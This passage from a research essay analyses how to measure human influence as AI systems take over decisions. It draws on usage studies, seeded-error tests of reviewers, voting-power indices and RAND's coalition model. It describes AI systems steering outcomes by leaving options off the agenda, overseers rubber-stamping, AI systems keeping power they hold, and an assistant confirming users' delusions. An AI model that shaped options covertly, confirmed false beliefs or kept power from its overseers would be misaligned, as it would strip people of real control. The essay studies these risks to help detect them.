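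The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that thousands of outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If more complex tasks also tend to have higher stakes, weighting the actions by stakes would lower the human share.

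Approvals and interruptions do not reveal whether a decision that a person makes with AI help still reflects that person's values. *Who's in Charge?* investigated this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

- The assistant may distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
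- The user may hand over moral judgements, for example about whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user may hand over actions that express personal values, for example by sending intimate messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The other two severe ratings were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

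These figures are for potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows someone's values. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user acting on distorted beliefs, and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values. Both are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking the assistant's advice may never return to mention it. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later said "it wasn't me". A decision share based on who pressed "send" would count those messages as entirely human.

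Neither study can measure the human share of decisions across society. Both cover one company's products, and their data mostly exclude the decisions with the largest weights, those made in boardrooms, courts and ministries. Both also leave out decisions that people make without AI, so they have no denominator for a human share. Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff check an agent's work, and the conversation study could not track users across conversations. AI models classified the data in both studies. In the conversation study's validation, over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

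The trend over time is also uncertain. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. *Who's in Charge?* could not determine whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Adoption figures and rubber-stamping

It is much easier to measure how widely people use AI than who makes which decisions. Dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence* gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society to warn of gradual disempowerment. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be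 getting much more of the software they want. AI's share of research work is ambiguous in the same way.

Anthropic's coding data support Krueger. In typical sessions, each instruction from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Expert sessions also reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as novice sessions. The people who delegated more work per instruction therefore got what they wanted more often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if more delegation always meant less influence. This is only a correlation, however, and a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

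Krueger suggests adding other kinds of evidence, such as surveys or interviews that ask people whether they feel disempowered. Anthropic (2025) similarly combined usage data with 53 interviews and a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers. However, self-reports could fail where people are most disempowered. In the conversation study, users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude confirmed continued to believe them.

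Krueger also suggests testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. He argues that an artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while someone who prompts an image generator is mostly choosing among its outputs. A ministry might run such a test by giving officials 100 new benefit claims and asking them to forecast what its AI system will do with each. Poor forecasts would be evidence against human control, but good ones would not prove it, because officials might be able to predict the system's decisions without being able to change them.

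Krueger's most practical suggestion is to send human overseers cases that they should flag and count how many they miss. This would reveal rubber-stamping, where overseers approve AI decisions without real scrutiny. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes the same kind of test for financial companies. The company would send reviewers proposals with material errors and block the proposed actions before they had any effect. It would also record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

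A company can estimate the 30% in the purchasing example directly by seeding errors, but it needs many of them for a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 6 out of 20, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. If they catch 60 out of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 24% to 37%. A company that makes ten $1 million purchases a year cannot hide 200 fake ones among them, so it would have to test its reviewers on smaller purchases and assume they are at least as careful with large ones.

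A commenter on Krueger's post agreed that such tests would probably catch many failures, but said they concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to test, and do not cover institutional reasons why oversight fails when it could have succeeded. An organisation may be unwilling to respond because of legal liability, or may respond slowly to a problem its staff correctly identified. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of errors and feel able to object to 60% of those they notice, and the organisation acts in time on half of their objections. Human review then corrects 27% of errors, but a test that checks only whether reviewers notice the error would give a figure of 90%. A better test would let the seeded error run further and check whether the organisation cancels the purchase.

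*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) also gives reason to consider more than the reviewer. It examined 695 documented incidents with deployed AI systems and found failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the model.

### Delegation that increases control

A low decision share may not be a bad sign at all. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in the interests of the people it serves. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that handles complex problems better could increase "our effective control of the situation". He expects people to do almost none of the decision-making eventually. What matters to him is whether the decisions are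 good for people, or what people would have wanted. (Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that the right to spend resources matters more than who makes the decisions.)

The manager from Aghion and Tirole's model illustrates Davidson's point. Without the AI system, she gets the project she wants 20% of the time. With it, she gets that project with probability

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9,

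or about 88%. She still settles only a fifth of the decisions herself, so a decision share would record a heavy loss of influence while she gets her way far more often than before.

Whether she has influence depends on why *α* is high. The AI system's proposals may match her wishes because it follows them, in which case the proposals would change if she changed her mind, and she has influence by delegation. But they may also match because her interests happen to coincide with the system's for now, or because she takes her opinions from it. A decision share could account for this by scoring a delegated decision highly only if the outcome would still have matched the person's wishes had those wishes been different.

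Park's experiments come close to testing for this. Park gave several models 20 two-option scenarios and varied the context to see whether the models would reverse their recommendations. Park could also compare versions of Meta's Llama from before and after the training that vendors use to make models safe and honest. The later version was much less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate reasons to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

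Park also derives how far a model has to move. If it recommends an option with probability *p* by default, the smallest shift that stops it from favouring that option is

−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)).

The required shift is 0.51 nats when *p* is 90% and 2.76 nats when *p* is 99.9%, where the nat is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. This suggests that current training can make an adviser less responsive to legitimate changes in what its users want. It doesn't refute Davidson, who means more by "aligned" than having gone through a vendor's safety training.

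Jan Kulveit replied that Davidson should specify whom a government's AI systems are aligned *to*. He argues that if they serve the state as an institution, no human has real power over them and people will merely rubber-stamp what they do. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. (The human decision share could be very high in that dictatorship, because it does not measure how few humans are deciding.) Kulveit also doubts that formal power will keep turning into real power. His example is Britain's tax authority, which descends from medieval customs offices and still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer has much say in how much it collects or what the money is for.

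Davidson asked in return why the officials would not anticipate this and adjust the AI systems' goals. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power subtly or seamlessly, since one was beheaded and another deposed. This is a good objection to using the monarchy as evidence that power can slip away unnoticed. The example still works for measurement, because documents continued to name the king as the source of decisions that other people made, regardless of how he lost his power.

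The dispute is partly about how reliable the AI systems will be. Davidson agrees that competition to hand over decisions would be much more dangerous if AI is misaligned, and he thinks the scenario in which every human loses influence is far less likely without misalignment. The human share of decisions would fall whether or not AI is misaligned, so it cannot be used to tell which case a society is in.

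### Applying the four tests

A decision share would need a companion measure of whether a person could resume the work, because the share alone does not distinguish delegation that people can take back from real loss. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests several measures for agents that hand control back to a human, including how long the person takes to respond, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Being able to reverse individual actions is a weaker condition. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample irreversible, but a company might be able to cancel every order its AI system places and still have no employee who knows how to do the purchasing. The software can also make taking back control disruptive. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 AI agents, the only way to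 halt one agent on some business platforms is to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment.

The measure can give early warning if its publisher breaks it down by size of decision. Organisations will probably delegate small decisions first, as in the purchasing example, where AI made 99% of purchases by number before it made any of the large ones. A single stakes-weighted figure would hide this. People may also scrutinise large decisions less over time while still signing them, and only repeated tests would detect that.

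Decisions are hard to observe at every level. Companies hold the logs of who approved what, and no statistical office collects them. Measuring effective influence also requires experiments inside organisations, such as planting errors, and nobody can do that in a cabinet's deliberations about going to war. For the few decisions with enormous weights, the score will depend on interviews, documents and judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

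Counts of human approvals are very easy to satisfy on paper. The EU's AI Act is already meant to ensure more than formal approval. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the Act requires a human to be able to override a high-risk system, but not to be present while it operates. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and stop it. Even so, an organisation might comply by employing a trained overseer with a working stop button who never has enough time or information to use it.

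Seeded errors are harder to fake, provided an outsider designs them. A company that tests itself can plant obvious mistakes or warn its reviewers beforehand. Even a reviewer who catches every planted error has shown only that she can block a bad proposal, not that she could get a better one adopted.

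## Veto power and the groups that can decide

Veto power allows a member only to block a proposal, not to get one adopted. This difference matters most when several members decide together, because then few of them can act alone. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, describes a voting rule by listing the groups that can settle a question if their members agree.

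Suppose a hospital buys equipment through a committee of three: a human director, an AI system that checks finances and an AI system that checks clinical safety. A purchase goes ahead if the director and at least one AI system approve it. Any set of members is a coalition, and a coalition is decisive if its members can pass a purchase whatever the others want. This committee has three decisive coalitions: the director with the finance system, the director with the safety system, and all three members. The first two are minimal because neither would stay decisive if it lost any member. Napel (2017) explains in *Voting Power*, a handbook survey, that the minimal coalitions are enough to reconstruct the whole rule, provided that a decisive coalition always stays decisive when members join it.

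The director belongs to every decisive coalition, so she has a veto. But she is not decisive by herself, so she cannot buy anything unless an AI system agrees.

### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses decisive coalitions to track people's collective ability to shape outcomes. It proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems. These metrics can apply to a hospital committee or a parliament, since both have coalitions.

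In the model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. People can lose their places in decisions (disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain decision-making power (enfranchisement), or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). The first two often happen together. Suppose the hospital committee once had three human members, any two of whom could approve a purchase. AI systems then replaced two of them, one at a time, and the hospital later gave the remaining director a veto.

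| Committee and rule | Minimal coalitions | Places in them held by people | Can AI systems decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, any two decide | 3 pairs | 6 of 6 | No |
| Two people and one AI, any two decide | 3 pairs | 4 of 6 | No |
| One person and two AIs, any two decide | 3 pairs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| One person and two AIs, person has a veto | 2 pairs | 2 of 4 | No |

Every minimal coalition has two members at every stage, so the size metric stays the same. It would change if, for example, a council in which eight members had to agree were replaced by a panel in which two were enough. Composition is more informative here, but an average can hide the most important change. When the second AI system joins, the human share of the minimal coalitions falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the AI systems can for the first time approve a purchase that every human member opposes.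 A regulator would want to know about that possibility separately from the percentage.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition must then contain this one, so each of its members can block any decision and nobody outside it can affect a result. Napel calls such a rule a unanimity game, because the coalition's members must all agree.

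However, a group can reach the end state without any AI. A club whose human members decide everything unanimously has only one minimal coalition, which contains all of them. The hospital committee would also reach the end state if it dismissed the safety system, because the director and the finance system would then form the only minimal coalition. The director would keep her veto and might be no worse off. The number of minimal coalitions therefore measures how concentrated power is, and only the composition metric shows whether people are losing power.

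The definition also describes a rule at one moment, while irreversibility is a claim about what happens later. It comes closest to implying irreversibility if "all choices" includes the choice of future voting rules, because outsiders then cannot lawfully change the rule without the coalition's consent. But the members could still agree to admit others, and outsiders could ignore the rule, as revolutionaries do.

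The rest of the case for irreversibility is informal. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their power. AI systems in control would have to choose to return it, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complex. The first reason is strong if the final coalition consists only of AI systems that want to keep power, but weak if those systems do what people ask. The other two are plausible forecasts about people's training and institutions, but they don't follow from facts about coalitions, and testing them would require evidence about organisations.

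### Indices of voting power

Mathematicians and lawyers have long tried to work out how much power a voting rule gives each member. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the first scientific answer to the statistician Lionel Penrose in 1946. Other researchers forgot his work and reinvented it several times, so his measure is now usually named after John Banzhaf, a lawyer who arrived at much the same idea in 1965.

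The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote changes the result, if every other member votes yes or no independently with equal probability. The two AI systems on the hospital committee can vote in four equally likely ways. The director's vote matters in the three cases where at least one of them votes yes, so her score is 3/4. The finance system's vote matters only when the director votes yes and the safety system votes no, so its score is 1/4, and the safety system's score is the same. Dividing each score by the total of 5/4 gives the normalised Banzhaf index: 3/5 for the director and 1/5 for each AI system.

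Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The index treats members as joining a proposal's supporters one at a time, perhaps with the most enthusiastic first. The member who completes a decisive coalition is pivotal, and a member's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. Three members can join in six orders. The director is pivotal in the four where she comes second or third, so she scores 2/3, and each AI system scores 1/6.

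The sociologist James Coleman separated blocking from initiating. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed the formal power of members to prevent or initiate action, and also the power of the whole body to act. With equally likely votes, the hospital committee approves a purchase in three of eight voting patterns, so its power to act is 3/8. The director could have stopped all three purchases by changing her vote, so her power to prevent action is 1. In three of the five patterns where the purchase fails, a yes from the director would have saved it, so her power to initiate action is 3/5. (This equals her normalised Banzhaf score only by coincidence.)

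These are the director's scores under the actual rule and three alternatives:

| Rule | Banzhaf, absolute | Banzhaf, normalised | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director and at least one AI | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Any two of the three | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Director and AIs that always vote together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

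If the committee moved from "any two" to "all three", the director would gain a veto but lose most of her ability to get a purchase approved. Her normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices would both stay at one third, because the three members would still be equal. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover object to treating influence as a fixed quantity that members divide among themselves. They accept that a share makes sense when members compete for a prize, such as money that the winners split. But when the question is whether a proposal passes, everyone's influence can rise or fall together. A report on the human share of voting power should therefore include the absolute figures too.

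The United Nations Security Council is an extreme case. Coleman found that its structure nearly immobilised it from the beginning, and that enlargement further reduced its power to act. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If nobody abstains and all voting patterns are equally likely, a resolution had a 2.8% chance of passing. The present Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes, including the same five, which lowers the chance to 2.6%. A permanent member's power to prevent action is 100%, but its power to initiate action is only 2.7%. If countries tried to keep control of AI through such a body, each could block almost any decision, but they would rarely be able to act together.

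The indices also assume that members vote independently, which is doubtful for AI systems. If both systems on the hospital committee run on the same model, they may interpret a proposal the same way and make the same mistakes. If they always vote together, as in the last row of the table, the director's power to initiate falls from 3/5 to 1/3.

The error grows as more AI systems join. Suppose the hospital adds eight more and still requires only one AI system to agree with the director. If the systems vote independently, at least one will almost always say yes, so the director's power to initiate rises to 0.998 and her Shapley–Shubik score to 0.91. If all ten are copies of one model, her true power to initiate is still 1/3. A hospital that fills its committee with copies could therefore report that human power is near its maximum. Before using any of these indices, an auditor would have to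 find out which AI systems tend to agree and treat each such group as a single voter.

### Agenda control

Even a perfect count of votes would miss the third route in the RAND model. Suppose the director wants to replace the hospital's old scanners with a model that her own staff can repair (option *a*). Her second choice is a leased scanner that only the vendor can service (option *b*), and her last is keeping the old scanners. The AI systems search the market and put only *b* before the committee. She approves it because the only alternative is keeping the old scanners.

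The director still has a veto, the minimal coalitions are the same, and her scores are still 3/5, 2/3, 1 and 3/5. The minutes record a unanimous vote, but the AI systems determined the outcome, which was her second choice.

If she has heard of *a*, she can ask for it, or reject *b* and hope that the AI systems offer something better. If she hasn't, she has no reason to object, and she would say in a survey that she is satisfied with her influence. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options that an AI system had excluded.

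A second example illustrates how much control of the agenda can matter. Suppose the committee sets an annual equipment budget, currently £20 million. The director thinks £50 million would be best, both AI systems favour £100 million, and each member votes for whichever of the proposal and the current budget is closer to what it wants. If the AI systems could decide alone, they would choose £100 million. The director would veto that, because it is further from her preferred figure than the current budget is. But she will accept any increase that keeps the budget below £80 million, so the AI systems propose £79 million and she approves it. If she wrote the proposal herself, she would propose £50 million, and the AI systems would accept that as an improvement on £20 million.

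The veto therefore reduces the budget by £21 million, and the right to make the proposal would reduce it by another £29 million. The veto's value also depends on what happens if the committee rejects the proposal. If the budget would fall to zero without an agreement, the director will accept anything below £100 million. The AI systems can then propose £99 million, so the veto has almost no effect.

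Political scientists had a similar dispute about the European Union. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that power indices ignore the EU's complicated procedures and its members' preferences. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) replies that a constitution should not depend on what its current members want, since governments and their policies keep changing. An index that ignores preferences is useful for judging the rule itself. The paper adds that analysts can model complex procedures by combining several simple voting rules.

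This is a good defence of leaving out preferences, but the right to set the agenda is part of the rule, so an index should include it. Suppose only the finance system may propose purchases to the committee, and proposing a purchase counts as voting for it. The safety system's approval then makes no difference, because every purchase that reaches a vote already has the finance system's support. The only minimal coalition is the director with the finance system, which is the RAND model's formal end state. The director's normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik scores fall to 1/2, and her power to initiate falls to 1/3.

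This correction is worth making, but it is incomplete. The director and the finance system now have equal scores, although in the budget example the member that makes the proposal does much better than the one that can only accept or reject it. A yes-or-no model does not represent the difference between £50 million and £79 million. Felsenthal and Machover discuss a "strategic" measure by three other political scientists that does. It compares how far the outcome is, on average, from what a member wanted with how far it is from what a dummy wanted, where a dummy is a member whose vote never matters:

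strategic power = (dummy's distance − member's distance) ÷ dummy's distance.

Felsenthal and Machover suggest using a dummy who is equally likely to favour the proposal or the status quo. If the committee adopts £79 million, the dummy's average distance from that outcome is £29.5 million and the director's is £29 million, so the director scores about 0.02. If it adopts her proposal of £50 million, she scores 1.

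The score therefore reflects agenda control, but it can also reflect luck. If the AI systems happened to want £50 million too, the director would score 1 even if she had no vote. The measure also requires someone to specify what members want and which proposals are likely. Felsenthal and Machover acknowledge that this is difficult, and it would be harder still when the members include AI systems whose preferences nobody can describe with confidence.

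Napel notes that standard indices can be quite good first approximations, even for EU procedures in which the European Commission makes the proposals. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary institutions, but less so about a committee that learns about its options mostly from AI, because EU governments have their own officials and can hear about an excluded option from someone else. Developers may also settle some of the agenda before a committee meets, when they train an AI system to rate some options above others. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to the wider problem of how society can control AI.

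### Vetoes too slow or costly to use

A legal veto can also lose its effect because using it takes too long. If the director needs two days to review a transaction that an AI system completes in a second, the money will be gone before she can object. The same can happen when there are too many decisions to review. If 400 purchases arrive every week and each takes two hours to review properly, a director who spends all of a 40-hour week on them can review 20. Her power to prevent is still 1 on Coleman's measure, but 95% of purchases go through without her review.

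She might be right not to look. Suppose 2% of proposals are bad and would cost the hospital £1 million each, while the others would each save it £50,000. Approving a proposal unread has an expected value of

0.98 × £50,000 − 0.02 × £1,000,000 = £29,000,

so she should not reject proposals blindly. A perfect review would avoid the bad ones, which is worth £20,000 per proposal on average. If the review costs £25,000 in specialists' time, a sensible director will never pay for it and will approve everything. Like the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, she has even less reason to check as the AI system improves.

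A veto may also be too politically risky to use. British monarchs still have the legal right to refuse assent to a bill, but none has refused since 1708, and one who tried would probably endanger the monarchy. An official who rejects the advice of a usually reliable AI system takes a similar but smaller risk, because people will blame her if the decision turns out badly.

However, a veto that nobody uses may still be effective. In the budget example, the director never votes no, but the AI systems request £79 million instead of £100 million because she could. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking three warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret because it is zero both when an AI system recommends only what people will accept and when people have given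 up rejecting anything. The time available is easier to interpret, since nobody can properly review 400 complicated purchases in a week.

Vetoes also protect whatever happens by default, which may no longer be what people want. Suppose the director wants to remove the finance system. If removal requires a committee vote, her veto doesn't help, because she needs an AI system to vote with her. But if the finance system's mandate expires each year unless the committee renews it, she can end it by voting no. A renewal clause thus lets people use a veto to take back what they have delegated, as long as the hospital can still run without the system.

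### Minimum participation and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the makeup of these coalitions in their assessments of AI risk. They also suggest that organisations and governments should track it over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own.

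A minimum could mean at least two things. A law might require every decisive coalition to include a person, so that AI systems can never decide alone and people together can block anything. Or it might require that some decisive coalition consist only of people, so that people together can act without AI. The hospital committee meets only the first requirement. The earlier committee of two people and one AI system, in which any two could decide, meets both. To preserve people's ability to change course, a law needs both requirements.

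Requiring every decisive coalition to include a person can be a weak safeguard when there are many people to choose from. Suppose any one of ten managers can approve a purchase together with an AI system. This meets the requirement, but the AI system can take each proposal to the manager most likely to agree, so all ten would have to refuse to stop it. Assigning each proposal to a random manager or requiring several approvals might work better, though either would make decisions slower.

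The main drawback of any such minimum is that it slows decisions. The delay may be acceptable when a hospital buys a scanner, but it could be dangerous when an operator has to respond to a failing electricity grid or a missile. In those emergencies, people could set the rules in advance and review the results afterwards, but then almost no humans would be counted as taking part in each decision. Moon and Boudreaux say that thresholds should reflect what each domain requires for legitimacy and reversibility, which leaves the hardest judgements to whoever writes the rules for that domain.

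They also recommend evaluating how AI systems affect human decision-making, alongside existing tests of capabilities and safety. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

An auditor has to examine how each organisation uses a model as well as the model itself, because the same model could suggest wording to one hospital's director and have a vote on another hospital's committee. The organisation might also change the arrangement after the audit. For example, a clerk might, without the board ever knowing, let an AI system pay invoices below a certain amount, which creates a new decisive coalition with the system as its only member.

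Agenda control would be the hardest part to audit, because the auditor has to find options that the AI system left out. A hospital could ask independent staff to draw up their own shortlist for a sample of purchases and show both lists to the director. If she prefers something that only the staff found in 12 of 60 cases, the AI system left out a better option in at least a fifth of the sample. An auditor could also plant a suitable offer among the suppliers' bids and check whether it reaches her. Both methods need people who know the market well enough to recognise a good option. If the staff use a similar AI system to compile their list, they may leave out the same things.

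Moon and Boudreaux's last recommendation is to assess whether an organisation still has the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making. The hospital might run purchasing without AI for a week each year and record what goes wrong. The exercise would cost money and probably lead to some worse purchases, so a hospital under financial pressure would be tempted to drop it after a few uneventful years.

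### Applying the four tests

Coalition measures can distinguish delegation from loss of control better than ownership or a count of decisions can, but only if they are applied to the decision to remove the AI systems. The coalitions that approve purchases, for example, reveal little about whether people could take the work back. If people are decisive for removal, they still have the legal means to reverse the delegation, and an exercise like the hospital's would show whether they also still have the skills.

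The formal measures are likely to lag behind real changes in influence. A voting rule changes only when someone amends it, so the director's scores could stay the same for ten years and then fall suddenly. During those years the AI systems might take over the agenda, the number of proposals might grow tenfold, and her staff might forget how to evaluate a scanner. Averages over thousands of committees would change more gradually and could give some warning if organisations gave AI systems votes on minor matters first. Trends in the time available per decision would probably give an earlier warning.

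The voting rules of parliaments and many companies are public. Within organisations, software permissions often record who can approve what, so an auditor could list some decisive coalitions directly. Calculating the indices is seldom the main obstacle. A committee of 30 has over a billion possible coalitions, but Napel describes shortcuts for weighted votes and ways to estimate the indices from a random sample. It is much harder to observe informal rules, such as an understanding that nobody rejects a proposal the finance system has rated as safe.

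An institution could satisfy every formal measure by giving one overworked person a veto. The veto would raise both a minimum that counts people in coalitions and Coleman's power to prevent. The power to initiate is harder to fake if an auditor tests it in practice. The auditor could ask the director to choose a purchase that no AI system has proposed, and record whether she gets it, how long it takes, and how much of what she originally wanted remains in the version the committee approves.

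## Control over investment and research direction

Control over new investment may matter more than control over what already exists, because today's investment becomes part of the economy's future stock of machines, buildings and software. A hospital's equipment, for example, reflects years of past decisions about what to buy. If AI systems chose every purchase from today, most of the equipment would at first still be what people had chosen, but the AI systems would replace each scanner that wore out with one they preferred.

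A short equation describes the process. Let *x*(*t*) be the human-directed share of the stock in year *t*, meaning the part whose purpose people chose, whoever owns it. Let *d* be the fraction of the stock that the economy renews each year, and *f* the human-directed share of new investment. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*)*x*(*t*) + *d·f*.

Suppose people chose the purpose of all existing capital (*x* = 1), the economy renews 30% of it each year, and people choose the purpose of only 10% of new investment. After one year, *x* is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. After five years it is about 0.25, and it keeps falling towards 0.1. This would happen even if people owned every machine throughout, because the equation does not include ownership.

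The speed depends on *d*. If the economy renewed only 5% of its stock each year, *x* would still be about 0.80 after five years. But *d* rises with economic growth, because a growing economy adds new capital as well as replacing old. If 5% of the stock wears out each year and the total grows by a proportion *g*, then *d* = (0.05 + *g*)/(1 + *g*). That is about 7% when the stock grows by 2% a year, 27% when it grows by 30%, and 52% when it doubles. Faster growth from AI therefore shortens the time before people's past choices stop mattering.

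The same equation also allows recovery. If people regained control of 90% of new investment after those five years, *x* would rise from 0.25 to 0.45 within a year. But they may not be able to regain it. Existing assets earn the profits that pay for new ones, so the systems that run today's companies may also decide what to build next, and *f* would then depend on *x*. If *f* is always 90% of *x*, and *d* is still 0.3, the human-directed share falls by 3% a year. This decline is much slower, with the share halving in about 23 years, but it continues toward zero instead of leveling off above it.

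The model's assumption that an asset's purpose is fixed after construction is clearly too simple. This is roughly true of a railway line, but the operator of a data centre can switch it to a different job within hours. For flexible equipment like this, who can change the current purpose matters more than who chose the original one.

### Income, votes and practical control

Owning a company usually brings rights to income and to vote. Practical control, the ability to change how the company's assets are used, may belong to someone else. Suppose a teacher's pension fund owns shares in a freight company that AI systems manage. The teacher receives the income, the fund casts the votes, and the AI systems decide which depots to build. In this case, *f* depends on whether the teacher or the fund could get the depots built somewhere else.

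*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control over capital they give citizens. It leaves aside how the state would raise the money. The table lists the proposals from least control to most and shows the three kinds of right separately.

| Scheme | Income | Votes in companies | Practical control |
|---|---|---|---|
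| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners give | None | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | None | Only through laws and taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | The state votes | Through the state as shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Dividends on citizens' own shares | Citizens vote, if the shares carry votes | Through company boards |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | The same | The same | Owners can redirect, stop or destroy particular equipment |

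A sovereign fund has an advantage over taxation when companies can move, because a company that relocates may escape a country's taxes and regulations but still has to answer to its shareholders. Universal basic capital goes further by removing the state as an intermediary. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has several dimensions, and that a democratic fund using its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders.

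They also write that any sovereign fund or universal capital scheme gives unambiguously more control than a basic income. This seems too strong, since they allow for schemes with non-voting shares. Such shares give a citizen income that does not depend on next year's budget, but no more say over what the company builds than a cash payment would.

### Why give people control and not cash?

The main argument for control is that a basic income may not last once people are no longer needed, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions look after people partly because they need them. A basic income also requires companies to keep obeying the state. Trammell and Ho explain that democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the industrial revolution partly because industry needed literate workers in cities, who could organise strikes. Kill switches would partly replace the strike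 by letting people turn off some capital, much as strikers withdraw their labour.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, above all the elderly. Rich people also have a reason to keep a tax system going, because each person's taxes fund the courts that make the others pay theirs. But Trammell and Ho observe that the same reasoning would support relying on philanthropy if robot owners happened to make donations a condition of cooperating with each other. They know of nobody who proposes this, because a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the arrangement.

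The example of the elderly is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on conditions that would not hold if nobody's work were needed. Pensioners were once workers, today's workers expect to be pensioners, and taxes from people with jobs still fund the state that pays their pensions.

Even if control is valuable, the state need not provide it. People could spend a basic income on bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or they could buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide control directly. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership of capital could harm everyone else, especially if the owners could turn their capital into autonomous drones. And the state might provide control more cheaply, because large investors can buy into private companies and a single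 fund can coordinate millions of votes.

The harm from concentration is probably the best of these reasons, because a vote is worth much less to its owner than to society. If a million shareholders with one vote each voted at random, each would cast the deciding vote in about 1 ballot in 1,250. A sensible person would therefore pay almost nothing extra for a voting share. If everyone reasoned this way, anyone who wanted the votes could buy control of the company cheaply.

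Kill switches avoid this problem, since each owner can act alone. Trammell and Ho include them mainly to illustrate an extreme case of the principle, and warn that building them badly into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. A switch that can only stop a machine gives its owner no more than a veto. Coverage also falls if new machines come without switches. If the economy replaces 30% of its capital each year with such machines, coverage drops from 100% to 17% in five years.

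### Doing research and directing it

Research limits what anyone can invest in later. For example, a hospital cannot buy a scanner that nobody has developed. People can take part in research by setting the goal, choosing the next step, or doing the work. In a vaccine laboratory, a person might decide to work on malaria, an AI system might choose each experiment, and robots might carry it out. Most of the published figures on AI's part in research come from Anthropic and OpenAI, both reporting on themselves.

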